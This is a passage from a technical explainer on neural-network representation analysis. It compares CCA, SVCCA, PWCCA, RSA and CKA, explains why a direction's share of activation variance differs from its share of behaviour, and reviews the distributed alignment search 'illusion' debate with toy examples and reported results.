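where X has one row of centred activations per condition and q is the label rescaled to length 1. Here, R² is 4/20. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, include this formula in a comparison of similarity scores. If we stretch the format axis to ±20, the share falls to 4/1,604, or about 0.25%.

### Canonical correlation analysis

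CCA starts from two tables, X and Y, with one row per example and the same examples in the same order. We subtract the average from every column, then look for weights w and s that make the weighted sums Xw and Ys correlate as strongly as possible:

maximise wᵀΣ_XY s / (√(wᵀΣ_X w) × √(sᵀΣ_Y s))

Σ_X and Σ_Y are the covariances of the two tables over all examples, and Σ_XY is the covariance between them. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, give the standard solution:

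1. Whiten both tables by multiplying X by Σ_X^(−1/2) and Y by Σ_Y^(−1/2), so that each table varies equally in every direction.
2. Compute the covariance between the whitened tables.
3. Take its singular value decomposition. The singular values are the canonical correlations, and the singular vectors give the weights once we undo the whitening.

The output is a list of as many correlations as the smaller table has columns. Each pair of weighted sums is uncorrelated with the earlier pairs. The correlations are also the cosines of the principal angles between the spaces that the two tables' columns span, where each column is a vector with one entry per example. Researchers usually average the correlations, or their squares, to get a single score.

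Whitening discards all information about how strongly each direction varies, so rotating, stretching or mixing the columns of either table in any invertible way doesn't change the score. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, considered this an advantage because it allows comparisons between layers and networks. A linear layer that follows could also undo such a change. Kornblith and colleagues object that training does depend on scale, and that networks trained from different random starting points have similar large principal components. CCA gives the same score to two networks that match only in their largest components as to two that match only in their smallest.

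In the four-condition example, we can use the activations as X and the test label as Y. The weights (1, 0) reproduce the label exactly, so the canonical correlation is 1. The correlation is still 1 when the format axis is at ±20, although the label's share of the variation has fallen to 0.25%.

### With a binary label, CCA gives the Fisher discriminant

When Y is a single label, CCA finds the same direction as a familiar probe. Suppose a fraction p of the prompts are tests. The squared correlation between the scores Xw and the label is the variance between the two classes divided by the total variance:

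ρ² = p(1 − p)J / (1 + p(1 − p)J), where J = (w·Δ)² / (wᵀΣw)

The Fisher discriminant maximises the ratio J, where Σ is again the covariance within a class. Because ρ² rises whenever J does, canonical correlation and the Fisher discriminant both give the direction Σ⁻¹Δ. *Joint association and classification analysis of multi-view data* (2018) derives the related result that, when two sets of measurements have only class membership in common, the discriminant directions of each set are among its canonical directions.

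In the earlier example with Δ = (3, 1) and Σ = diag(9, 1), the largest possible J is 2. With equal classes, ρ² is 0.5/1.5, or 33%. The activation share along the Fisher discriminant was 36%, which is close to ρ² only by coincidence. Halving the spread within each class raises ρ² to 67% but leaves the activation share at 36%. A canonical correlation with a label therefore measures detection, so it has the same limits as AUROC when used as evidence of how much the feature explains.

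### Perfect scores from too few examples

If there are no more examples than dimensions, CCA will usually find a perfect correlation with any label, just as a linear classifier can separate randomly labelled examples. With 200 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, it has 4,096 weights to satisfy 200 equations. In the four-condition example, adding a third coordinate that wasn't a combination of the first two would give every labelling of the conditions a canonical correlation of 1.

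Kornblith and colleagues prove a more general version. If two activation tables have at least as many columns as rows, and their rows are linearly independent, some invertible matrix turns one table into the other. Any score that is unchanged by invertible linear transformations must therefore be the same for both tables, whatever we compare them with.

Having somewhat more prompts than dimensions only partly solves the problem. For random labels, the expected ρ² is d/(n − 1), so 10,000 prompts and 4,096 dimensions give a correlation of about 0.64 by chance. As with any probe, we should fit the weights on some prompts and compute the correlation on others.

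Adding a constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrices, a method called canonical ridge, also helps. With a binary label, it gives the same family of directions that Sadeghi and Becker studied. Kornblith and colleagues find it less useful for exploration, because someone has to choose the constants and the score becomes harder to interpret.

### SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA

Raghu and colleagues removed noisy directions before running CCA. Their method, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), keeps enough principal components of each table to account for 99% of its variance, runs CCA on those components and averages the correlations. They had some evidence that few directions matter, since an image classifier stayed nearly as accurate when they projected a layer of 512 neurons onto its first 25 SVCCA directions.

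A cut based on variance can also remove the feature of interest. When format is ±2, it accounts for 80% of the variance, so SVCCA keeps both axes and returns 1 for the test label. When format is ±20, it accounts for 99.75%, so SVCCA drops the context axis and returns 0. The score is still 1 at ±9 and falls to 0 at ±10. SVCCA could also drop a feature that matters for behaviour but accounts for little of the variance.

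Morcos and colleagues kept all the directions but weighted them. They had found that many canonical correlations between a layer during training and the same layer at the end kept changing after the network's performance had settled. They took these directions to be noise, which a plain average would count as heavily as the rest. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) instead gives each canonical correlation a weight αᵢ, so that directions that account for more of X count for more. The weight is the sum of the absolute dot products between the columns of X and the correlation's weighted sum of those columns, rescaled to length 1.

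With one label there is only one canonical correlation, so weighting changes nothing and PWCCA also returns 1. Weighting can matter if we add a second column to Y. Suppose this column is unrelated to both axes, with the values 1, −1, −1 and 1 for (1, 2), (1, −2), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2). The canonical correlations are now 1 for context and 0 for format. Their plain average is 0.5, but PWCCA gives context a weight of 2 and format a weight of 4, so its score is 2/6, or 0.33. The score also depends on which table comes first, because weights computed from Y would be equal and give 0.5.

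Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring both the dot products and the correlations turns PWCCA into linear regression. The weights in the example become 4 and 16, which gives 20%, the share we started with.

### Representational similarity analysis

RSA compares distances between examples instead of looking for matching directions. Neuroscientists developed it to compare brain regions, species and models. To test whether activations reflect context, we proceed as follows:

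1. Compute the distance between the activations for every pair of examples. For n examples, this gives n(n − 1)/2 distances.
2. Build a model table for the hypothesised feature, with 0 for each pair that shares a context and 1 for each pair that doesn't.
3. Correlate the two lists of distances.

To compare two neural networks, we replace the model table with the distances from the second network. If the distances are Euclidean, the result stays the same when we rotate the activations, shift them all by the same vector or multiply them all by a constant, but it changes when we stretch one axis.

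In the four-condition example, the correlation between the context table and the squared distances is −0.28. It is negative even though context contributes to the distances, because two conditions that share a context always differ in format, and format separates conditions more than context does. If we put ten prompts at each of the four points, context's share remains 20% but the correlation becomes 0.22. With many prompts, the correlation approaches 0.24. Its square is then about 6%, so the squared correlation doesn't equal the share either.

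The result also depends on the choice of distance and correlation. With ordinary rather than squared distances, the four conditions give a correlation of −0.34. The original method in neuroscience, which Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) describe in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, compares the tables using Spearman's rank correlation. For the squared distances here, Spearman's correlation is exactly 0, and it stays at 0 when format is stretched to ±20 because the order of the distances doesn't change.

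We can still recover the share with a model table for each feature. In the example, every squared distance equals 4 times the entry in the context table plus 16 times the entry in the format table. Regressing the distances on both tables gives these weights, and context's part of the total is again 16/80. This works because squared Euclidean distances add across perpendicular features.

Studies of language models often use several model tables but usually compute a separate correlation for each. *Beyond Language* (2026) has tables for concept, surface form, text statistics such as token count, and natural language versus formal notation. It also warns against treating the pairs as independent, since each of N examples appears in N − 1 of them. With 100 prompts there are 4,950 pairs, and an ordinary significance test would greatly overstate the evidence. A permutation test avoids this by repeatedly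 shuffling the prompts' labels, rebuilding the model table and recomputing the correlation.

### High RSA scores and causal effects

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, compared RSA with interventions on attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. They wrote 1,050 prompts covering seven relations, such as antonyms, in three formats: open-ended in English, open-ended in another language, and multiple choice. For every head in four Llama and Qwen models, they correlated how similar its outputs were for each pair of prompts with whether the pair shared a relation.

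They also measured each head's causal effect by inserting its average output on intact prompts into prompts with scrambled examples and recording how much the probability of the correct answer rose. Ranking heads by causal effect gave a very different order from ranking them by RSA score. In Llama-3.1-70B, the top 20 heads in the two rankings didn't overlap, and the top 100 shared only six. Patching between formats identified the same causal heads, so the mismatch wasn't simply due to patching within one format.

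The heads that RSA selected could still influence the output when amplified by steering. In one example, Opiełka and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-70B towards the antonym of "salty" with vectors from multiple-choice prompts. The vector from the high-RSA heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 percentage points. The vector from the causal heads mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, by 53 points, because it carried the multiple-choice format along with the relation. When the vectors came from prompts in the same format as the steered prompt, the causal heads worked better. So a high RSA score can identify information that transfers well between formats, but not necessarily the parts of the model that normally produce the answer.

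*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) uses a similar concept score, with control tables for answer format and alphabet. It states that the score doesn't prove causal use. RSA scores can also be higher for features that are easy to compute than for harder ones that matter just as much.

### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a close relative of RSA that compares tables of dot products. For centred tables X and Y, the linear version is

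CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) explains that both RSA and linear CKA essentially compare XXᵀ with YYᵀ, and Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, note that the two are equivalent if RSA includes an extra centring step. Kornblith and colleagues show that CKA also resembles CCA with each match weighted by the variance of the directions involved, so it ignores rotations and overall scale but not stretching. In the four-condition example, CKA with the test label is 0.24, or 0.0025 after stretching.

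The table shows how all these measures respond when only the format axis changes.

| Measure, with the test label | Format at ±2 | Format at ±20 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation (regression R²) | 20% | 0.25% |
| CCA | 1 | 1 |
| SVCCA with a 99% cut | 1 | 0 |
| PWCCA | 1 | 1 |
| RSA, squared distances | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| RSA, ranks | 0 | 0 |
| Linear CKA | 0.24 | 0.0025 |

### Choosing a method

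CCA can test whether a linear combination of activations reproduces a label or a feature of another model, regardless of its scale. RSA and CKA show whether two representations place the same prompts close together and the same prompts far apart. The regression R² directly measures the share of variation that a known label accounts for. Like the other methods, it needs no shared coordinates, because we can compute it separately in each layer, model or training checkpoint and compare the percentages.

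Without a label, CKA has often been better than CCA at matching layers. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers with the same architecture from different random starting points and checked whether each layer was most similar to the corresponding layer in the other networks. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and the versions of CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA between 1.4% and 15.1%. But in transformers, the type of network behind language models, all the methods did reasonably well in most comparisons, and the best one depended on where in the layer the activations came from.

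Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, tested whether similarity scores could distinguish families of vision models with different architectures or training methods. Across 35 models, RSA separated the families best (d′ = 3.95), closely followed by linear CKA (3.91). A flexible linear mapping from one model to another separated them less well. This is evidence that distances capture something characteristic of a model, but not that they capture any particular feature.

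Two models can score as highly similar even when one lacks a feature that the other represents. Suppose a second model represents format exactly as in the example but has no context axis, so its conditions sit at (0, ±2). Its RSA correlation with the first model, using squared distances, is 0.97, and so is its CKA. If these were the same model before and after fine-tuning, someone could conclude from such a score that almost nothing had changed, even though the model had lost its representation of being tested. Comparing only prompts in the same format would reveal the loss.

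### Correcting for sample size and dimension

RSA and CKA avoid CCA's guaranteed perfect score, but small samples inflate CKA too. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that ordinary CKA tends towards 1 even for unrelated random tables as the number of dimensions grows relative to the number of examples. For two such tables with n examples and d dimensions of equal variance, the expected value is about d/(n + d), which is 0.95 for 200 examples and 4,096 dimensions. Real activations have a lower baseline because a few directions contain much of the variance.

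A debiased version of CKA removes the terms that compare an example with itself and adjusts the centring. It ranges from −1 to 1 and averages about zero for unrelated tables. The correction assumes that the examples are independent draws, so it doesn't suit a small set of conditions chosen to balance one another. In the four-condition example, it changes CKA from 0.24 to −0.28, the same value that RSA gives.

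Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, use a correction that works with any similarity score. They shuffle the examples in one table, recompute the score and repeat this, 200 times in their synthetic tests. They then set a threshold τ that about 5% of scores would exceed by chance. For a score s with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

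Calibration turns a raw CKA of 0.97 with a threshold of 0.955 into 0.33. The calibrated score measures how far the similarity exceeds chance, so it isn't a share of the behavioural difference either. Shuffling can't correct CCA when there are too few examples, because every shuffled table also gives a perfect correlation.

Reporting only the best layer inflates these scores too, and comparing two 32-layer models gives 1,024 pairs of layers to choose from. Gröger and colleagues therefore apply each shuffle to all layers at once, record the highest score, and compare the highest unshuffled score with these. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still leaves some inflation. The same procedure works for a label if we shuffle the labels, recompute the score at every layer and keep the highest.

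These corrections changed the evidence for a prominent claim that language and vision models develop increasingly similar representations as they improve. Gröger and colleagues reanalysed 204 pairs of models using 1,024 images with accompanying text. Linear CKA's correlation with the language models' performance ranking fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 afterwards. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a score that only compares each example's nearest neighbours in the two models.

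Recording only some of the neurons creates the opposite bias. Kang and colleagues show that CCA and CKA then underestimate the similarity between the full representations, and *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) finds that correcting CKA for limited examples does not remove the bias from recording too few neurons. This bias matters mainly for brain recordings, since researchers can normally record every number in a language model's activation.

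Shuffling assumes that, if there were no relationship, any example could equally well be paired with any other. Groups of related prompts break this assumption, so Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles that preserve the groups.

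## Why the share of activation is not the share of behaviour

An activation share measures how far a model's activations move along a direction. The effect on behaviour also depends on how strongly the later layers respond to that movement, which varies greatly between directions. A short formula combines the movement and the response, and explains why a single direction can seem to account for more of a change in behaviour than the complete activation does.

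### The first-order formula

The gradient g of the behavioural margin has one entry for each number in the activation, equal to the rate at which the margin changes when that number changes slightly. Backpropagation computes all the entries in one pass. Moving the activation by the full difference Δ changes the margin by about g·Δ. This is a first-order approximation, because it takes the rate of change to be constant over the whole move.

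A component swap along u moves the activation only by (u·Δ)u, so it changes the margin by about (g·u)(u·Δ). Dividing by the full change gives

behavioural share along u ≈ (g·u)(u·Δ) / (g·Δ)

For a subspace, the numerator becomes (Pᵀg)·(PᵀΔ). The activation share, (u·Δ)²/‖Δ‖², doesn't contain g at all, so the two shares can differ widely. Suppose Δ = (10, 1) and g = (0.1, 3):

| | First axis | Second axis | Total |
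|---|---|---|---|
| Squared difference | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| Activation share | 99% | 1% | 100% |
| Change in margin | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Behavioural share | 25% | 75% | 100% |

Over any set of perpendicular directions that spans the space, the contributions to the margin add up to g·Δ, just as the squared lengths add up to ‖Δ‖². But the contributions are products, so unlike squared lengths they can be negative. If g were (−0.1, 3), the first axis would lower the margin by 1 and the second would raise it by 3, for a total of 2. The behavioural shares would then be −50% and 150%. A share above 100% therefore means that the rest of the difference moves the margin the other way.

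Adding αu changes the margin by about α(g·u), so steering measures how sensitive the margin is to u but not how far the model itself moves along u. In the table's example, steering by one unit has 30 times as much effect along the second axis as along the first, but the second axis accounts for only three times as much of the change in behaviour.

The shares also have a simple form in terms of angles:

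activation share = cos²(u, Δ)

behavioural share ≈ cos(u, g) cos(u, Δ) / cos(g, Δ)

If u points along Δ, the behavioural share is 100%, because the swap replaces the whole difference. It is also 100% if u points along g, even though the activation share of that direction is only 1.8% in the example. These two directions are 82° apart, so a behavioural share of 100% doesn't identify one direction as the explanation.

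With many prompts, we should multiply the gradient by the difference for each prompt and then average the products, because multiplying the average gradient by the average difference can give a different answer. Suppose one question has Δ = (1, 0) and g = (1, 0), and another has Δ = (−1, 0) and g = (−1, 0). The margin rises by 1 on both, but the average difference is zero, so the product of the averages is zero too. This could happen if a change of condition strengthens the correct answer, and the correct answer is A for one question and B for the other.

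### Equal importance, unequal variance

To test how much variance can differ from importance, we need a network in which we know how much each feature matters. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small four-layer networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones. Each network had two outputs, one for an easy feature (the value of a single input) and one for a hard feature (whether the sum of four other inputs was odd). The features were statistically independent, each determined exactly one output, and the trained networks computed both perfectly on new examples.

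Lampinen and colleagues then examined the last hidden layer, from which a single linear step computes both outputs. For each feature they calculated the regression R², the share of the variation in the activations explained by the feature's value. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which later discussed these experiments, reports an R² of over 50% for the easy feature and around 5% for the hard one.

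The formula shows that a small activation difference can change an output as much as a large one. A difference of 3 with a gradient of 1 changes the output by 3, and so does a difference of 0.3 with a gradient of 10, even though the first difference has 100 times the squared length of the second.

Lampinen and colleagues' 2024 experiments included a causal check. For each feature, they computed the difference between the activations predicted with the feature present and absent, then added or subtracted multiples of this vector on every test example. Moving along the easy feature's vector flipped the easy output on every example and never changed the hard output. Moving along the hard feature's vector did the reverse, except when they moved extremely far. Flipping the hard output took a much smaller movement than flipping the easy one, so the network was more sensitive along the hard feature's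 direction, even though activations varied less along it.

Part of the imbalance arises because the networks learned the easy feature first, and its variance kept growing while they learned the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the imbalance shrank but didn't disappear. A network can also compute a complicated feature in several ways, which spreads the feature's variance over more directions. The imbalance disappeared only when the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance due to every pattern of that feature's four inputs.

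Other factors that affect a feature's share of variance have little to do with its importance. Features present in 10% of the training examples took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in half. In transformers, features that came earlier in the model's output generally took up more variance, as did features with more possible values. Simpler features don't always take up more variance, though. One type of image network represented shape more strongly than colour, even though it learned colour faster. We therefore can't correct an activation share with a fixed allowance for difficulty.

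### What variance-based analyses miss

PCA finds the directions with the most variance, so in these networks it found the easy feature. The first two components separated the examples into two clusters by the easy feature, with no visible effect of the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only these two components, accuracy on the easy output remained perfect, but accuracy on the hard output fell to chance and stayed there until they kept at least four components.

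Regression has the same problem. Someone who read R² as importance would conclude that the easy feature is about ten times as important as the hard one. Lampinen and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders may also neglect low-variance features, because they are trained to minimise squared reconstruction error and missing such a feature adds little to that error.

RSA gave misleading comparisons between networks. A network that computed both features looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature and very different from one that computed only the hard feature. In some comparisons, networks trained on the same hard features looked less similar to one another than to networks trained on easy features of the same inputs. Using cosine instead of Euclidean distances gave similar results.

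Giving every direction equal weight would create a different problem by amplifying variation that is mostly irrelevant to behaviour. With two outputs, only two dimensions of the last hidden layer can affect the answers.

Lampinen and colleagues (2025) use homomorphic encryption to show how little a system's internal representations can, in principle, reveal about its computation. This encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces an encrypted result, which decrypts to what the same step would have produced on the original data. A system can therefore use a feature throughout a calculation even though no simple analysis of its internal state, such as a linear probe, would find it. The example is not evidence that language models work this way. Calculating with encrypted data is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues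 suggest that such limits may push learned systems towards simpler formats.

Lampinen and colleagues still consider representational analysis useful. The easy features it finds do affect behaviour, and the network that computes both features looks like the one that computes only the easy feature because they share that computation. The variance a feature accounts for can also influence later learning. When they trained new classifiers on the activations to predict a label that both features predicted equally well, the classifiers relied more on the easy feature if both were highly predictive. But the analysis may be incomplete, because a researcher who doesn't already know which features to look for can miss the weak ones.

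Interventions alone may not reveal every feature that drives a model's behaviour. Researchers usually use PCA, regression or clustering to choose which features to intervene on, so they may never test a feature with little variance. A strong intervention on one feature can also overwhelm the contributions of others, so that feature looks like the only cause. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend describing a system's behaviour as fully as possible and checking which parts the known features don't explain.

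### A direction made of two unrelated parts

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a direction by its effect on the output, so it doesn't rely on variance. It starts with a random direction and two prompts that should get different answers. It replaces the component of one prompt's activation along the direction with the same component from the other prompt, then adjusts the direction so that the output moves closer to the other prompt's answer. It repeats this over many pairs of prompts while keeping the model's weights fixed.

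A direction found this way can change the answer for a misleading reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that it may combine two parts. The disconnected part differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output (u·Δ is large and g·u is zero), while the dormant part could affect the output but is the same in both prompts (g·u is large and u·Δ is zero). A swap along either part alone doesn't change the answer, but both factors are nonzero for their sum, so a swap along it can.

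Their toy network copies its input x to its output. The hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second number plus the third. Suppose x is 1 in the run we change and 5 in the run we copy from, so Δ = (4, 0, 4). A swap along (1, 1, 0)/√2 moves the activation by (2, 2, 0), from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had copied the whole activation. But the network normally passes the input to the output through the third number, which this swap doesn't change. The second number is 0 for every input unless a swap changes it.

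The contributions still add up, because another direction cancels the excess:

| Direction | Activation share | Behavioural share |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1), the normal route | 50% | 100% |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2, the mixed direction | 25% | 100% |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | 25% | −100% |
| Total | 100% | 100% |

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, then name John again as he gives something away, and stop just before the recipient's name, "Mary", which the model should supply. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on information about which name came first, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used DAS to look for a name-order direction in that MLP's 3,072 hidden activations. A matrix maps these activations to the 768 values that the MLP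 adds to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space have no effect on later computation.

They also trained a direction in the residual stream after layer 8. At least one later component can read any direction there, so they counted as "read" only what three attention heads known to be important for this task could read. They swapped activations between sentences with opposite name orders, and the table gives the average reduction in the margin between the correct name and the repeated one. A reduction of 100% brings the margin to zero, and a larger one reverses the model's preference.

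| What they replaced | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the part that they ignore | 0% | 13.9% |

Patching the MLP's whole state slightly strengthened the correct answer, so the 46.7% can't be a share of what the MLP normally contributes to the change. Removing the part of the direction that nothing downstream reads also eliminated most of the effect. Training on too few examples doesn't explain the result, because the direction was tested on new names, objects, places and sentence templates. It was even possible to find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

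The residual-stream direction, by contrast, kept most of its effect without the ignored part. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction the important attention heads were most sensitive to. Makelov and colleagues concluded that this direction was faithful to the model's computation, so they don't reject component swaps or DAS altogether.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

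Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, dispute this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that the next step ignores, so a useful direction will often have an ignored part. On this view, the ignored part results from the geometry of the activations and isn't a sign of error.

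Wu and colleagues use the toy network to argue that the test would reject the direction that Makelov and colleagues regard as correct. The third number carries the signal, but the part of its direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap using this vector has only 20% of the original effect. However, this vector has a length of only 0.45, and Makelov and colleagues rescale such vectors to length 1 before swapping. Rescaling restores the effect to 100%, although Wu and colleagues say it makes the discrepancy larger.

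The mixed direction also passes the rescaled test. With only one output, the part of any direction that affects the output lies along g, and a swap along g always has the full effect. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works. In GPT-2, the part that affects later components can point anywhere in a 768-dimensional space, so the fall from 46.7% to 13.5% is more informative.

Wu and colleagues object that the MLP direction in GPT-2 changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that the margin can halve without changing the answer, as when the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues reply to this kind of concern that several components often contribute to the same signal, and three with effects of this size would together change the answer. This is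 another reason to measure shares with the margin rather than with accuracy.

Wu and colleagues make a stronger criticism of a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues looked for directions that changed a fact, such as the city where a model places the Eiffel Tower. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues say that such a direction may only return the other fact's answer, and probably wouldn't work for facts outside that pair.

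The two sides also interpret the dormant route differently. Wu and colleagues would regard well-supported examples as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". Makelov and colleagues accept that an MLP could contain two real signals that cancel each other, but consider this implausible because, by their argument, such pairs would exist in every MLP between two components that communicate a feature. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). The conference version keeps the word "illusion" and adds that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

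We can measure a behavioural share without settling the terminology. Even if the dormant route is a real part of the model, it doesn't explain the difference in behaviour between two conditions if switching between them never activates it.

### Why training can produce more than the whole

The residual-stream results contain another puzzle. The direction that Makelov and colleagues judged faithful reduced the margin by 140.7%, although replacing the complete activation reduced it by only 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain when a part can exceed the whole and why training tends to find such parts. They average the products of gradients and differences over all the prompt pairs in a matrix

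M = symmetric part of the average of gΔᵀ

where taking the symmetric part means averaging a matrix with its transpose. They prove that, to first order:

- A swap along u has an average effect of uᵀMu, which lies between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of M.
- Whole-state patching has an average effect equal to the trace of M, which is the sum of its eigenvalues.
- The effects along any complete set of perpendicular directions add up to this trace, so one direction exceeds the whole exactly when the others have a negative total.

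In their two-dimensional example, Δ = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1), so whole-state patching changes the margin by 1. The eigenvalues of M are 1.207 and −0.207, and the best direction lies halfway between Δ and g, 22.5° from each. A swap along it moves the activation by (0.854, 0.354), which changes the margin by 1.207. The second coordinate moves by 0.354 even though it was the same in both conditions. A swap along the perpendicular direction moves the activation by (0.146, −0.354), which undoes that movement and changes the margin by −0.207. The best direction has an activation share of 85% and a behavioural share of 121%, but it represents the change between the conditions less cleanly than (1, 0) does.

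If g is (0, 1) instead, patching the whole state has no effect, but a swap along the direction halfway between Δ and g changes the margin by 0.5. Makelov and colleagues described this combination of disconnected and dormant parts.

When all the prompts share one gradient direction, the largest effect relative to the whole is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the gradient and the average difference. For Δ = (10, 1) and g = (0.1, 3), the result is 4.27. One direction would then have a behavioural share of 427%, and the perpendicular one would have −327%.

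Angles this large are common in language models. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured θ at the last layer and last token, where the activation alone determines the output. On tasks with two possible answers, the median was 79.7°. At that angle, the direction that the margin depends on has an activation share of about 3% but a behavioural share of 100%. The best direction could produce 3.3 times the whole effect.

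How close DAS gets to that maximum depends on its training objective. The usual objective, cross-entropy, rewards a higher probability for the other prompt's answer, so it keeps rewarding a larger effect even after the swap has reproduced the whole change. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared cross-entropy with two alternatives in 14 models of 124 million to 32 billion parameters, starting each objective from the same random directions.

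| Training objective | Effect at the last layer relative to whole-state patching |
|---|---|
| Raise the probability of the other prompt's answer (cross-entropy) | Median of 1.64 to 3.00, depending on the model |
| Match the other prompt's probabilities for every possible next token | Median of 0.91 to 1.06, depending on the model |
| Match the change in margin from whole-state patching (squared error) | Median deviation of 3.0% |

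The cross-entropy directions exceeded the whole effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. When the task with names was tested on new templates, they still exceeded it in all 13 cases with two names. Testing on new prompts identifies directions that work only on the training prompts, but the excess can come from a movement that works equally well on both.

The same thing happened at earlier layers. In six smaller models, cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 locations that the change in the prompt could reach. At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the total change between the two prompts. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the effect of whole-state patching at each location,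 the excess largely disappeared.

Mean-difference directions were much less affected, because they aren't optimised to produce a larger effect. When the task with names was excluded, swaps along these directions produced 0.88 times the summed effect of whole-state patching, and swaps along the average gradient produced 0.93 times. Swaps along the direction halfway between the two, which required no training, produced 2.11 times the whole-state effect.

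These results change how a ranking of methods should be interpreted. On CausalGym, a benchmark for finding where models represent linguistic features, DAS has a median score two to three times that of whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute this lead to the excess rather than to better localisation.

### A check for reported effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps whenever someone reports the effect of a learned direction:

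1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same location, with a confidence interval. Since another part of the prompt may have to change too, also measure how much the location adds when patched together with one other part, and use the larger result.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the choice of direction and don't treat it as stronger evidence about the location.
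3. If the reference is not clearly above zero but the learned effect is, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the model uses that location.

They also recommend repeating the swap with all later attention weights fixed at their original values, which shows how much of the effect depends on changing where the model attends. In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-0.5B completes "This movie is" with a positive or negative word after a film review. The effects below are fractions of the total change between a positive and a negative review.

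| Location | Learned effect | Whole-state effect | Ratio | Removed by fixing attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% |
| Last layer, last token | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |

The whole-state effects suggest that the model relies more on "sweet" at layer 8 than on "cherished" at layer 10, although the learned effects alone might suggest the opposite.

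The effect of patching the complete activation at one location may differ from the total change between the conditions. In the film review, patching either of the two changed words at layer 2 had about half the effect of patching the whole layer, because the output still depended on the other word. Mixing activations from two runs can also produce more than the total change. In Pythia-410m, patching complete activations at two words produced about 120% of it at layers 14 and 15. A report should therefore give both the direction's share of the effect at its location and that location's share of the total.

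A ratio near 1 doesn't prove that a direction represents the right feature. The mixed direction in the toy network has exactly the same effect as the complete activation, so its ratio would be 1. A ratio above 1 doesn't prove that a direction is wrong either, since other evidence supports the residual-stream direction in GPT-2, whose ratio is above 1.

### Where the first-order account fails

The formula assumes that the gradient barely changes while the activation moves. Suppose the margin is the product of two numbers that both go from 0 in one condition to 1 in the other, so the margin also rises from 0 to 1. The gradient at the start is (0, 0), which predicts no change, and the gradient at the end is (1, 1), which predicts a change of 2. The gradient halfway between, (0.5, 0.5), predicts the correct total and gives each number a 50% share, even though changing either number while the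 other stays at 0 would leave the margin at 0.

For this reason, Tanyel and Ayvaz compute g at the midpoint between the two activations, which removes the second-order error for whole-state patching but generally not for a swap along one direction. At the last layer, the approximation worked well in 13 of the 14 models, where the first-order estimate of the whole effect differed from the measured effect by a median of 0.05% to 3.8%, depending on the model.

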